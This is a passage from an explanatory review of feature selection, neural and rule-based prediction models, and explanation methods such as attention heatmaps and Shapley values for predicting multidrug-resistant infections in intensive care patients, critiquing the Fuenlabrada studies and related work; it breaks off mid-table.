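Group LASSO fits all the features at once, so it can drop a feature that repeats another, but its choice between the two is unstable. In the example above, the penalty would be the same however the total coefficient was split between ventilation and sedation. In real data, where two such features are nearly identical, which one it keeps can depend on a few patients. Group LASSO would also drop carbapenem, because a linear model gives the drug one fixed effect, and in these patients its effect reverses depending on whether they are ventilated.

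### Permutation importance

Permutation importance starts from a model that has already been through training. The researchers measure the model's performance on validation patients, whom they held back from the training data. Then they shuffle one feature among those patients, so that each patient gets somebody else's values, and measure again:

importance of f = performance on the real data − performance after shuffling f

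Shuffling a feature's values leaves its distribution unchanged but breaks its link with the label. A large drop in performance then means that the model depends on the feature. Martínez-Agüero and colleagues describe swapping the feature's value with that of another feature. But they also say that the feature's distribution stays the same, which is generally true only if values are swapped between patients, so they probably did that.

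Importance measured this way applies only to the model tested. Suppose a model has learned the exact rule in the example from the ventilator and carbapenem rows, and so classifies every patient correctly. Shuffling the ventilator row lowers its accuracy by 50 percentage points on average, and shuffling the carbapenem row lowers it by 37.5. Sedation, which this model doesn't use, has an importance of zero. A second model that learned the same rule from sedation instead of the ventilator would be just as accurate, but the ventilator would then have an importance of zero.

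### Results at Fuenlabrada

In 2022, Martínez-Agüero and colleagues ran the bootstrap, conditional mutual information and group LASSO on windows of three, four, five and six days. A feature went on a method's list if the method selected it for at least two of the four window lengths. The bootstrap list had 40 of the 50 features, and the other two lists had 19 each. The group kept the 26 features that were on at least two of the three lists. Of these, 14 were antibiotics the patient took, 11 described the co-patients, and one was ventilation.

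The two shorter lists were quite different. Group LASSO favoured features of the patient, and conditional mutual information favoured features of the unit. The published totals imply that the lists shared at most 12 features, because each had 19 and all 26 features that won the vote had to be on at least one of them. Two lists of 19 drawn at random from 50 features would share about seven.

The vote was also lopsided, because a feature on either short list needed only one more vote and the bootstrap list contained 80% of all features.

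Feature selection raised the mean ROC AUC only slightly, from 60.84% with every feature to 62.09% with the selected ones, across all combinations of model and data treatment. The results in the paper's table average 62.7% for the selected features, so the gain may have been slightly larger than the one given in the text. Scores improved in 18 of the 22 combinations, but the scores for a single combination typically had a standard deviation of two or three points across test partitions, which is more than the average gain.

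The February 2024 study used longer series and added facts fixed at admission. It found much bigger differences between methods:

| How the features were chosen | Mean ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| Conditional mutual information | 64.22% |
| Vote among the three classical methods | 64.38% |
| Bootstrap | 76.30% |
| Group LASSO | 76.98% |
| Permutation importance | 78.77% |

Martínez-Agüero and colleagues summarise the comparison as 78.77% for permutation importance against 70.46% for the classical methods. The second figure is an average of two good sets of results and two bad ones. Permutation importance is less than two percentage points better than group LASSO alone.

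Even that comparison favours permutation importance, because the group also tried longer lists from this method but reported only those with three, four or five time series, which gave the best results. The group did not choose among different lengths for the classical lists.

The poor result for voting is harder to explain. The best network overall had a ROC AUC of 76.74% with every feature, but only 66.95% with the features chosen by vote. Yet those features included every one that both the bootstrap and group LASSO selected, and each of those methods did well by itself. Perhaps each method also selected useful features that the other missed and the vote excluded. A vote counts how many methods select each feature, but doesn't test whether the chosen features work well together.

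The best model overall, at 84.33%, used three time series and three facts fixed at admission (age, the SAPS-3 severity score and the year of admission). The group ran permutation importance on five model designs, and the time series selected for each design included ventilation and the number of MDR co-patients. Adding a fourth and a fifth series lowered the score by less than the variation between test sets.

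### Why the lists disagree

Redundant features are one cause, as the ventilator and sedation rows showed. Intensive care records contain many of them because a very sick patient tends to receive many treatments at once. A method that tests each feature alone keeps all the redundant ones, while a joint method keeps one and may choose it almost arbitrarily. Testing features alone also can't detect those that matter only in combination.

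Small samples make feature selection noisier. The 2022 data contained 433 MDR patients, of whom about 300 would have been in a training set. If 2% of those took a rare antibiotic, only six patients would have taken it, and one or two more could decide whether the drug is selected. Conditional mutual information is affected most, because it keeps dividing the patients into smaller groups. Its poor result in February 2024 may be partly due to the longer series, because a yes-or-no feature over 14 days has 16,384 possible patterns. In July 2024, Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues scored each feature separately for each day and still found the method "highly sensitive to noise and parameter selection".

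Researchers can measure this instability by drawing many random samples of their patients, repeating the selection on each, and counting how often each feature is selected. A feature selected in 95 samples out of 100 is more trustworthy than one selected in 55. The Fuenlabrada papers use resampling inside the bootstrap test, but they don't report how often each finished list would change with a different sample of patients. The closest evidence they give is the 2022 comparison of four window lengths, where group LASSO produced notably similar lists for all four.

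### When test patients help to choose the features

A test set is meant to stand in for future patients. Selection leakage occurs when researchers use the test patients' labels to choose the features. The test set then no longer stands in for future patients, even if the model never trains on the test patients.

Choosing features using the test patients as well can make a useless model look accurate, as an extreme case shows. Suppose 100 MDR patients and 100 others each have 1,000 features, all decided by coin flips. By luck alone, the 20 features that differ most between the groups will differ by about 19 percentage points on average. A researcher picks those 20 using all 200 patients, scores each patient by counting how many of the 20 point towards MDR, and tests the score on a random third of the same patients. The ROC AUC will be close to 90%, but on new patients it will be 50% because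 the features are meaningless.

To avoid this, researchers have to divide the patients first and then select features using only the training set. If they divide the patients several times, they have to repeat the selection each time, and the selected features may differ.

It is unclear whether Martínez-Agüero and colleagues, the Fuenlabrada group, did this in 2022. They show one list of selected features for each method and window length, but they score the models on five test partitions. If these came from five random splits, a patient in one test set was usually in the training set of another, so a single list was probably chosen using data from some of the test patients. With 50 features and more than 3,000 patients, any inflation of the scores would be far smaller than in the coin-flip example. But the gain from selection was only one or two points, and leakage could account for some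 of it.

The choice of how many features to keep raises a similar concern. Martínez-Agüero and colleagues report performance on the test sets throughout, so if "best results" refers to those scores, the test data influenced that choice. Results differed little between three, four and five series, so the effect on the best model's score is probably modest.

### Boruta, LASSO and regression in other hospitals

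Many hospital studies from 2025 and 2026 select features with Boruta. *Development and validation of QuadraSynth ML*, a study of sepsis prediction, describes the steps. The researchers add a shuffled copy of every feature, called a shadow, to the data. They train a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, on the real features and the shadows. Over up to 100 rounds, they check which real features are more important to the forest than the best shadow. Shuffling turns the shadows into noise, so a real feature that doesn't rank above them is probably no better than noise.

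Boruta tends to keep every useful feature, even when several carry the same information, so many groups combine it with LASSO and keep only the features that both select. In *Developing and validating a machine learning model*, a study of septic shock related to MDR *Klebsiella*, Boruta selected 34 features and LASSO selected eight. Seven were on both lists, so the final list was the LASSO list minus one feature. As in the Fuenlabrada vote, the more lenient method changed little, and any arbitrary choice LASSO made between similar features would have remained in the final list.

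Requiring two selection methods to agree can also remove many features. *Machine learning-based risk prediction model for sepsis development* paired LASSO with a method that repeatedly discards the weakest feature of another type of model. The two methods selected 18 and eight features, with six in common.

A second filter does not guarantee that the remaining features are distinct, either. In *Development and internal-external validation of a machine learning-based risk prediction model*, which covers ventilated patients with chronic lung disease, Boruta cut the list to 12 features and LASSO then cut it to five. Three of the five, haematocrit, haemoglobin and red blood cell count, are closely related measures of red blood cells. The other two, creatinine and blood urea nitrogen, both reflect kidney function, so the list gives a doctor roughly two pieces of information about the patient.

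Some groups remove near-duplicate features beforehand, but they set very different limits. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning–based model*, a study of carbapenem-resistant *Acinetobacter*, found no pair of features correlated above its limit of 0.9. Its final 19 features include both ventilation and days of ventilation, and both central venous catheter and days with the catheter.

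In *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026) predicted MDR infection from data on the first 24 hours of intensive care, using the records of 48,501 patients at a Boston hospital. Their feature selection was more careful than most. They set the correlation limit for continuous variables at 0.6 and, from each closely related pair, dropped the variable with the weaker link to MDR. They then ran LASSO on 100 random resamples and kept the variables selected in more than half, and ran Boruta with five random seeds and kept those selected in at least four. The LASSO runs were the stronger test of stability because resampling changes the data, while a new seed changes only the algorithm's randomness. The two lists had 19 variables in common. The group used only the training set for all of these steps.

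Another common way to select variables ends with regression. In *An interpretable machine-learning model for post-admission reassessment of bloodstream infection risk*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with 50 variables for ICU patients with pneumonia. They applied Boruta, then tested variables in a logistic regression, first one at a time and then together. Six variables remained, all with p-values below 0.05. These p-values are hard to interpret if the earlier filters used the same patients, because variables that have already passed a test for association tend to look significant when tested again.

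Clinicians can also supply the list of features. *Machine Learning Models to Establish the Risk of Being a Carrier* took its main risk factors from the national "Zero Resistance" checklist. A list written in advance can't leak information from the test patients, although it may omit a predictor that the data would have revealed.

### What a short list tells a clinician

A model can't directly use a variable that isn't on its feature list, whatever method produced the list. A clinician can check the list without any knowledge of machine learning, and doing so can expose problems.

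One problem is that some selected variables are not available on the day of admission. Those that Song and colleagues selected include the length of the ICU stay and the results of sputum cultures. The algorithms had no information about when each value became available. The group acknowledges this and presents the model as a tool for reassessing patients later in their stay. When they left out the later variables, the ROC AUC at a second hospital fell from 70.3% to 63.2%.

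A clinician can also notice which variables are missing, but the list often doesn't show why. The 19 variables chosen by Yang and colleagues include no antibiotics because antibiotics weren't among the candidates, so their absence doesn't show that they were unimportant. The group lists antibiotics given before intensive care and existing colonisation among the important risks that its data captured poorly. Ventilation was a candidate but wasn't chosen, although 88% of the MDR patients were ventilated, compared with 77% of the others. Tube feeding was chosen, and the group notes that doctors tend to start it in sicker, ventilated patients, so it may carry much of the same information as ventilation.

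The list also doesn't show how the model uses each variable. In the regressions by Song and colleagues, each extra point on SOFA, a score of organ failure, multiplied the odds of a bloodstream infection by 1.08 when SOFA was the only variable. With the other variables included, it multiplied them by 0.93, so a higher score went with a lower risk, probably because the list contains a second severity score, APS III, which overlaps with SOFA. A reader who sees only "SOFA" on the list can't tell whether a higher score raises or lowers the predicted risk, or whether its effect depends on other variables, as in the eight-patient example, where a carbapenem points towards MDR in one patient and away from it in another.

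All of these methods select variables by their association with resistance, so a variable's selection is not evidence that it causes resistance. Tube feeding was the most influential variable in Yang and colleagues' final model, and 42% of MDR patients had received it, compared with 14% of the others. They attribute this mainly to how ill the tube-fed patients were, and warn clinicians not to change how they feed patients because of this finding.

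## Prediction models, from neural networks to readable rules

After choosing the features, researchers must choose a form for the model that turns a patient's grid into a risk. The Fuenlabrada group has tried neural networks with thousands of learned numbers, short lists of IF-THEN rules, and a method that compares each patient with earlier ones. Researchers elsewhere have used equations, and tree models with built-in restrictions. A clinician can see how some of these models work without any further tool. The models also differ in accuracy, although their published scores are harder to compare than they look.

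### A network with a memory

A recurrent neural network processes a stay one day at a time and carries a memory from each day to the next. The memory is a short list of numbers, h, which normally starts at zero. On day t the network combines that day's features, xₜ, with the memory from the day before, hₜ₋₁. The group's 2024 papers use a type called the gated recurrent unit (GRU). Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues give its equations in their July 2024 paper:

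- update gate: zₜ = σ(W_z [xₜ, hₜ₋₁] + b_z)
- reset gate: rₜ = σ(W_r [xₜ, hₜ₋₁] + b_r)
- candidate memory: cₜ = tanh(W_c [rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_c)
- new memory: hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ cₜ + zₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁

The network learns the numbers in W and b during training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The reset gate controls how much of the old memory goes into the candidate. The update gate then mixes the old memory with the candidate. A value near 1 keeps the old memory, and a value near 0 replaces it with the candidate.

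A simple example is a network with a single memory number and one feature, x, which is 1 on days when the patient is on a ventilator and 0 otherwise. Each day, the network keeps a fraction z = σ(2 − 3x) of its memory and replaces the rest with a candidate value, c = tanh(2x). On a ventilated day, it replaces 73% of its memory with a candidate of 0.96. On any other day, the candidate is 0, so the memory falls to 88% of its previous value. For a patient ventilated on days 2 and 3 of a five-day stay, the daily memory values are 0, 0.70, 0.89, 0.79 and 0.69. For a patient ventilated on days 4 and 5, the memory ends at 0.89. A last layer turns the memory into a risk, so the network can give the two patients different risks even though a simple count of ventilator days would be the same for both.

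Real networks are much bigger. With the 49 features of the basic Fuenlabrada set and 20 memory numbers, the equations contain 3 × 20 × (49 + 20 + 1) = 4,200 learned numbers. Each memory number combines all the features, so a clinician who saw the memory on day 5 could not tell which treatment had produced it. Martínez-Agüero and colleagues made this point in 2022 about the LSTM, a similar but older network than the GRU, with a third gate and a second memory.

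Martínez-Agüero and colleagues call their best-scoring model, from February 2024, multimodal because it combines the daily series with the facts fixed at admission. The network uses these facts to set its starting memory, so it begins day 1 with a different memory for an 80-year-old with a high severity score than for a healthy 30-year-old, and can make different predictions for them even if they receive the same treatment.

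They also tried a simpler combination, in which one network handles the fixed facts, another handles the daily series, and the final risk is a weighted average of their outputs. The best weights averaged 0.34 for the fixed facts and 0.66 for the daily series. These weights are easy to read, and the group concludes from them that the series matter more. This is probably right, since the series alone also predicted much better than the facts alone. But the weights don't show which series matter, and a network whose outputs hardly vary between patients could have a large weight and little influence.

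### Attention: a learned weight for every input

Attention is the group's main attempt to make a recurrent network readable from within. A small extra network looks at the patient's whole grid X and calculates a second grid A of the same size, with a weight for each feature on each day. The model then multiplies the two grids entry by entry:

A = softmax(WX + b), X′ = X ⊙ A

Softmax turns any set of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The GRU receives X′ instead of X. For example, if a patient took a carbapenem on day 3, the entry in X is 1, and the GRU receives 0.2 if the weight is 0.2, or 0.6 if the weight is 0.6. The group then draws the weights as a heatmap of features and days.

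In the February 2024 heatmap, ventilation has the highest weight, followed by the number of MDR co-patients. In the July 2024 heatmap, the highest weights go to earlier non-resistant cultures of *Staphylococcus*, *Pseudomonas* and *Acinetobacter*, a few antibiotics such as penicillins, and some of the antibiotics that co-patients were taking. Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues report that the remaining features have little or no importance. The weights differ even though both models had access to ventilation, MDR co-patients and earlier cultures from the same unit. The July model predicted a label for every day, which may explain part of the difference. The weights may also depend on details of the training.

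The February heatmap comes from a network that used all the features, so it doesn't describe the six-variable network that scored best.

### Whether attention weights are explanations

An attention weight shows how strongly the model scaled an input before passing it on, but it doesn't show how much that input changed the prediction.

The weights are always positive, so they don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk of resistance. In July 2024 the same three kinds of earlier culture had high weights in both MDR patients and other patients, but the researchers interpreted them differently in each group. They took a *Staphylococcus* or *Pseudomonas* culture in an MDR patient as a sign that resistance would follow, and a late *Acinetobacter* culture in a patient without MDR as a sign that the infection posed no MDR risk. They based these interpretations on the patients'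 labels, which a doctor at the bedside would not have.

Second, later layers can undo the scaling. If attention halves an input and the GRU doubles its weight for that input, the prediction stays the same.

Third, a weight can carry information about a different feature, because the extra network calculates it from the whole grid. Suppose every patient shares the unit with others, so the co-patient row is always 1 and can't distinguish one patient from another. Attention could give that row a weight of 0.9 if the patient is on a carbapenem and 0.1 if not. The GRU would then receive information about the carbapenem through the co-patient row, and heatmaps for patients on carbapenems would highlight that row.

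Language model researchers have argued over the same question. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could give almost the same prediction. If two conflicting heatmaps fit the same output equally well, there is little reason to treat either as the explanation for it.

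Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each prediction, after training, so no trained model had produced the alternatives. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to produce different weights, those weights were less useful for guiding a simpler model, which suggests that the original weights had captured something real. They also argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Attention may offer one plausible account of a prediction without being the only possible one.

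The Fuenlabrada design avoids one problem in that debate because it applies attention to the raw inputs, whereas the language models applied it to memories that already mixed several words. Wiegreffe and Pinter also suggested checks that would be easy to run here. One is to replace the learned weights with equal ones and see whether accuracy falls. The July paper reports a similar comparison, in which the GRU scored 74.08% without attention and 78.27% with it. Attention therefore seems to help prediction, although the extra network also gave the model more numbers to learn. To tell a stable finding from an accident of training, clinicians would need another of the checks, which is to retrain the model from several random starting points and see whether the same cells of the heatmap stand out each time.

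### Fuzzy rules and decision trees

In 2022, Martínez-Agüero and colleagues also built two models whose logic can be written out in full on paper. They first summarised each feature over the five-day window, for example by its mean, its standard deviation, or whether the patient had taken a drug.

One model is a list of fuzzy rules. A clinician helped to define five terms for each feature, from "Very small" to "Very big", and the terms overlap. If "Small" peaks at two co-patients and "Medium" at four, then three co-patients count as half Small and half Medium. This avoids a sharp jump in the prediction when a number crosses a threshold. An algorithm then learned which combinations of terms go with MDR. One of the resulting rules is:

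"IF # of AMR patients std is Big THEN output is AMR"

In this rule, "AMR" is the group's old term for MDR, and "std" is the standard deviation. The rule applies when the number of MDR co-patients varies a lot over the five days. A patient who spends all five days beside three MDR patients has a standard deviation of zero, so the rule doesn't apply. A quick reader might take it to mean that having many MDR co-patients raises the risk, which is medically sensible but isn't what the rule measures.

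Zero padding may explain why variation was useful. A patient who has been in the unit for two days, with three MDR co-patients each day, has the padded series 0, 0, 0, 3, 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.5. If the group summarised the series after padding it, the rule would pick out short stays near MDR patients. The paper's example is consistent with this, since the rule applied to a patient whose record was shorter than the window.

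The rules come with automatically generated explanations in ordinary language, which also need checking. According to one, a patient would have counted as MDR if antifungal use had been above 1.430, but in the paper drug use is defined as 1 for any use and 0 for none. The figure probably comes from a rescaled version of the variable, but a clinician would have no way of knowing this.

Two of the seven printed rules also seem redundant. Each has the same conclusion as the rule quoted above and the same conditions, plus one about another drug. They can affect a prediction only if the system adds up the support from every rule that applies.

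The other model is a decision tree, which splits patients into smaller and smaller groups until it reaches the final groups, called leaves. The algorithm chooses each split by how much it reduces uncertainty about the label, using the same entropy measure as in feature selection. The trees had 76.8 leaves on average, compared with 8.8 rules for the fuzzy model. A clinician can follow one patient's path down such a tree but would struggle to remember the whole tree.

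The number of fuzzy rules also varied across the five divisions of the data, with a standard deviation of 3.0, so a different sample of patients from the same hospital would have produced a noticeably different list of rules.

Both models learned from the patients' records and labels, not from the LSTM's predictions, so they are alternatives to the LSTM and can't explain it. To explain the network with rules, the group would have had to train the rules to reproduce its outputs and then measure how often the two agreed. The printed rules don't include ventilation, which the SHAP analysis ranked first for the network.

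### Comparing patients with earlier patients

The 2025 model assumes that similar patients tend to have similar outcomes, an idea familiar to doctors. Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues measure similarity with dynamic time warping, a method from speech recognition that matches two recordings of the same word spoken at different speeds. For patients, it matches similar days in two intensive care stays, even if those days fall at different points in each stay.

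The method fills in a table M, in which each cell compares day t of one patient with day s of another:

M(t, s) = δ(t, s) + the smallest of M(t−1, s−1), M(t−1, s) and M(t, s−1)

The term δ(t, s) is the difference between those two days. The three options allow the method to move forward in both stays or in only one. The last cell holds the total distance.

Two patients might have ventilator rows of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, 1, 1, 1. A day-by-day comparison finds a difference on day 2. Time warping matches the first patient's two unventilated days with the second patient's one, and the first patient's two ventilated days with the second patient's three, so the distance is zero. This ignores when ventilation began, as intended, but also how long it lasted. Duration matters here, since the paper lists prolonged antibiotic exposure among the risk factors. The best version of the model compares all 49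 features of each day together, so it can stretch time only where the other features also allow it.

Stretching doesn't remove the padding problem from the 2025 windows. The method has to match the first days of two records with each other, and also their last days, so a record that starts with zeros stays far from one that ends with them.

The researchers convert the distances into similarities and give them to a support vector machine, a standard classifier. Its score for a new patient x has the form

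score(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ · similarity(x, patient j) + b,

where the sum runs over patients from the training data. In principle a clinician could ask which earlier patients pushed the score up and then look at their records. In practice there may be hundreds of them, each contributing a little, and the clinician would still have to work out what they had in common.

For a visual explanation, the group draws a graph in which each dot is a patient and a line joins two patients whose similarity exceeds a threshold. A small example with 24 patients contains a star-shaped cluster, mainly of MDR patients identified within 48 hours of admission, and a denser cluster that mixes MDR patients with others. The graph is hard to read with confidence because MDR patients are green according to the text but blue according to the caption.

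The same similarities also divide 842 training patients into five clusters. In the cluster that padding may have created, 95% of the patients have MDR. In the other four, the share is between 31% and 40%, so distinguishing among them helps very little with prediction. A model that used only membership in the 95% cluster would already reach a ROC AUC of about 67%. To reach the reported 81%, it would also have to rank the remaining patients with a ROC AUC of about 72%. If padding created the cluster, much of the model's apparent performance would disappear in a live unit.

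The classifier and the clustering method start from the same similarities but work separately, so describing a patient's cluster does not explain that patient's score.

### Equations and one-way restrictions

Symbolic regression looks for a formula instead of fitting the numbers in a fixed one. A program starts with random formulas built from the features and operations such as addition and multiplication. It scores them, keeps the best, recombines and alters them, and repeats this for many generations. A result might look like this invented example:

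score = 0.4 × days on ventilator + 1.2 × carbapenem × MDR co-patients

A doctor can put a patient's numbers into the formula and check the result by hand. The formula also shows that, in this model, a carbapenem matters only when there are MDR co-patients. Ferrari and colleagues (2024) used a version of this method to predict bloodstream infection and resistance from data collected on admission to intensive care. They optimized for several goals at once instead of a single measure of accuracy. The method has the same weakness as feature selection. When features overlap, quite different formulas can fit the data equally well, and the program prints only one of them.

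*ARMD-Predict* uses boosted trees, in which up to 500 small decision trees each correct the errors of those before them. Nobody can read such a model as a whole, but monotonic constraints guarantee part of its behaviour. The predicted chance that an antibiotic will work can't rise as a patient's record gains more resistant cultures or antibiotic exposure, and it can't fall as more time passes since those events. During training, the software rejects any split in a tree that would break these rules.

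A patient with no earlier resistant culture has no value for "days since the last resistant culture". The software would normally handle the missing value outside the ordered scale, so the researchers enter 99,999 days. This places the patient at the far end of the scale, where the constraint applies.

This constraint gives clinicians a guarantee that no heatmap can. It would rule out the one odd result from Zhao and colleagues, in which longer antibiotic use lowered a patient's predicted risk. But the guarantee holds only if all other inputs stay the same. The model does not constrain the effects of laboratory results or other illnesses, so changes in them can still raise a patient's predicted chance of successful treatment between two visits, despite a new resistant culture.

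A constraint can also be wrong. *ARMD-Predict* reports that *Enterococcus faecalis* is susceptible to ampicillin in 99.6% of cases and *Klebsiella pneumoniae* in 0.1%. Cephalosporins kill many *Klebsiella* but not enterococci, so a patient who has recently taken one might be more likely to have an infection that ampicillin can treat. The constrained model can't learn this pattern even if it is in the data, because the constraint rules out any exception to the general medical belief it enforces.

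### Comparing the scores

The table gives the main results from Fuenlabrada.

| Model | Data for each patient | Reported ROC AUC | Mean of sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 2022 | Five days | 66.73% | 66.73% |
| Fuzzy rules, 2022 (8.8 rules) | Five days, summarised | 56.76% | Not reported |
| Decision tree, 2022 (76.8 leaves) | Five days, summarised | 55.38% | Not reported |
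| Multimodal network, February 2024 | Up to 14 days from admission, plus three fixed facts | 84.33% | 76.05% |
| Attention network, July 2024 | Up to 14 days, with a label for each day | 78.27% | 72.93% |
| Similarity model, 2025 | Seven padded days | 81% | Not reported |
| Plain network, 2025 | The same seven days as one long list | 79.89% | Not reported |

These scores don't rank the models fairly because the windows, labels and MDR criteria differ. The padding in the 2025 paper and the use of days after the culture in the July 2024 paper may also have raised the scores.

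As the last column shows, the reported ROC AUC for the 2022 LSTM is exactly the mean of its sensitivity and specificity, (68.58 + 64.88) / 2 = 66.73, and the same is true of the other networks in that paper. This happens when researchers calculate the ROC AUC from yes-or-no decisions instead of predicted risks, which discards the risk ranking within the yes and no groups and usually gives a lower value. The ROC AUCs in the two 2024 papers were evidently calculated from the risks, since they are five to eight points higher than the mean of sensitivity and specificity.

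When both are scored on the same measure, the multimodal network improves on the 2022 LSTM by 9.3 points instead of 17.6. Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues nevertheless use the earlier 66.73% as a benchmark for their own 81%. The difference in measure may also explain part of the gap between the plain 2022 and 2025 networks, which had looked like a possible effect of padding.

All of these scores come from patients at the hospital that supplied the training data. Scores can fall sharply at other hospitals, as they did when Li and colleagues exchanged their models between Beijing and Boston. *ARMD-Predict* reports median scores of 77% for urine cultures and 70% for blood cultures from hospital inpatients, tested on unseen patients from the four centres that supplied its training data. It predicts resistance to single drugs and isn't specific to intensive care, so its scores can't be compared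 directly with those of the Fuenlabrada models.

Newer designs replace the day-by-day memory with a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, which uses attention to compare all parts of a record at once. *Explainable AI for Infection Prevention and Control* (2025) uses transformers to predict the acquisition of CPE, gut bacteria with enzymes that destroy carbapenems, in an Irish hospital. At Fuenlabrada, a transformer trained directly on the seven-day records reached 75.30%, slightly more than a GRU (74.69%) and an LSTM (74.14%), but less than the plain network.

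A few hundred MDR cases are very little data for such a network. The Irish paper cites one possible remedy, foundation models for health records such as BEHRT and Med-BERT. These first learn from the records of very large numbers of patients, typically by filling in hidden entries, and hospitals can then adapt them to a specific task with fewer cases. This could help with rare outcomes such as MDR, but it would also make the model's reasoning harder to check, because part of its training data would come from patients and hospitals that the local clinicians have never seen, and a single heatmap can't summarize its many layers of attention.

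### What the best score means on a ward

The multimodal network has a sensitivity of 79.47% and a specificity of 72.63%, and 19.2% of the stays in its data involved MDR. Per 1,000 stays, this works out as follows:

| | MDR | No MDR | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 152 | 221 | 373 |
| No alarm | 40 | 587 | 627 |
| Total | 192 | 808 | 1,000 |

About 41% of the alarms are correct. If the unit isolated every patient with an alarm, it would isolate about three patients without MDR for every two with it. Patients without an alarm are less likely than average to have MDR, but about 6% of them do, so staff couldn't use the model as a reason to stop screening.

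The model is still a clear improvement on the group's GRU with all the features and no fixed facts. At its reported sensitivity and specificity, the GRU would catch 149 of the 192 MDR cases and raise 324 false alarms. The better model would raise about 100 fewer false alarms per 1,000 stays.

A clinician should also not take the network's output as a probability. Because MDR is uncommon, Martínez-Agüero and colleagues made errors on MDR patients count more during training, with a weight β equal to the share of patients without MDR, or about 0.81. If the true risk is p, an ideal network trained this way gives

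output = βp / (βp + (1 − β)(1 − p)).

An output of 50% then corresponds to a true risk of 19%, and an output of 80% to a true risk of 49%. The 2022 and 2025 papers describe another method, removing patients without MDR until the groups are equal in size, which has much the same effect. A doctor who sees "80%" beside a convincing explanation will probably read it as nearly certain, when the true risk is about even. The hospital would have to convert the outputs back into true risks before showing them to anyone.

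### Whether readability costs accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that models for structured data with meaningful features can often be readable without losing accuracy, although many researchers assume otherwise. She argued that hospitals and courts should prefer readable models to explanations of opaque ones. Several comparisons in the Fuenlabrada papers are relevant to her claim about accuracy.

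The 2022 rules can be compared most directly with neural networks, because the group trained two networks with the same selected features, window, padding and balancing. The LSTM scored 64.18%, the plain network 62.78%, the fuzzy rules 56.76% and the tree 55.38%. Guessing scores 50%, so the rules had only about half of either network's small advantage over guessing. Some of that difference may come from the inputs, because the rules used summaries of the five days while the networks used every daily value. The tree was far longer than the fuzzy rules but scored slightly lower.

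The attention network, by contrast, beat the ordinary GRU by about four points. Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues conclude that their models don't suffer significantly from the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. That conclusion follows only if attention makes the network readable. The GRU behind the attention weights is as opaque as before, so the result shows only that adding a heatmap didn't reduce accuracy.

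In 2025 the similarity model beat the plain network on the same data, but only by about one point. The group chose the winning model from 72 combinations of similarity measure, data reduction and classifier, but tried only seven network designs. If the same test patients decided the winner, the best of the 72 combinations is likely to look somewhat better than it is. Logistic regression, the simplest of the three classifiers, came within a point of the best result. But its inputs were similarities that another neural network had compressed, so a doctor couldn't read its coefficients as the effects of treatments.

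The most encouraging result for readability is that a model with fewer inputs, which is easier to check, was also more accurate. In February 2024, a GRU using all the time series scored 75.50%, while one using only three scored 81.85%. Adding the three fixed facts raised the score further. The model with fewer inputs was more accurate even allowing for some optimism in how the group chose them.

A neural network may not be necessary with only six inputs. The published results don't show whether it is, because the February paper compares only neural networks, and combinations of them, on these variables. Testing a logistic regression or a short list of rules with the same six variables and the same patients would show how much accuracy the network adds. If the difference were a point or two, the unit could use a model that a doctor can work through on paper.

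## Post-hoc explanation: dividing a prediction among its causes in the data

Most neural networks are too large for anyone to read, so researchers often explain them with a second method after training. This post-hoc explanation usually gives each feature a positive or negative credit for its part in one patient's prediction. The "causes" it identifies are inputs that move the model's output, and they may have nothing to do with how the patient came to have a resistant microbe. A large credit for ventilation shows that the model's risk estimate depended on that input, but it doesn't show that the ventilator led to an infection or that taking the patient off it would have prevented one.

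### The Shapley formula

The best-known way to calculate these credits comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a payoff among players who had earned it together. In a prediction model, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the patient's predicted risk and a baseline risk. Let F be the set of all features, and let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. The credit of feature i is

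φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S.

The formula is simpler than it looks. Imagine revealing a patient's features one at a time, in a random order, and noting the predicted risk after each step. A feature's credit is the average change in risk when its turn comes, over all possible orders. Here is an invented patient with two features:

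| Features revealed | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.20 |
| Ventilation only | 0.35 |
| An MDR co-patient only | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.50 |

If ventilation comes first, it adds 0.15, and the co-patient then adds another 0.15. If the co-patient comes first, it adds 0.05, and ventilation then adds 0.25. Ventilation's average is 0.20 and the co-patient's is 0.10, which add up to the difference of 0.30 between this patient's risk and the baseline.

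The table shows that ventilation alone raises the risk by 0.15 and the co-patient feature alone raises it by 0.05. Knowing both adds another 0.10, which the Shapley rule splits equally between them. Half of the co-patient feature's credit therefore comes from its combination with ventilation, but a clinician who sees only the credits can't tell.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a family of methods that applies this rule to machine learning. They proved that if an explanation is a simple sum of credits, only Shapley values have three properties at once. The credits add up to the model's output. A feature that is missing from the patient's record gets no credit. If the model changes so that a feature contributes more in every combination, its credit can't fall. The proof is one reason SHAP is popular, but it doesn't specify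 how to calculate v(S), and different methods can give the same patient different credits.

### Features that carry the same information

Now suppose that ventilation and sedation carry the same information. The baseline is again 0.20, but the risk is 0.35 with either feature or both. Whichever is added first raises the risk by 0.15 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a credit of 0.075. Both look like weak predictors, although the information they share accounts for the whole difference from the baseline.

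A duplicate can also change the credits of other features, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues showed in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). Take the first example and add sedation as an exact copy of ventilation, so that knowing either one is as good as knowing both. The predictions stay the same for every real patient, but the credits change:

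| Feature | Credit without the copy | Credit with the copy |
|---|---|---|
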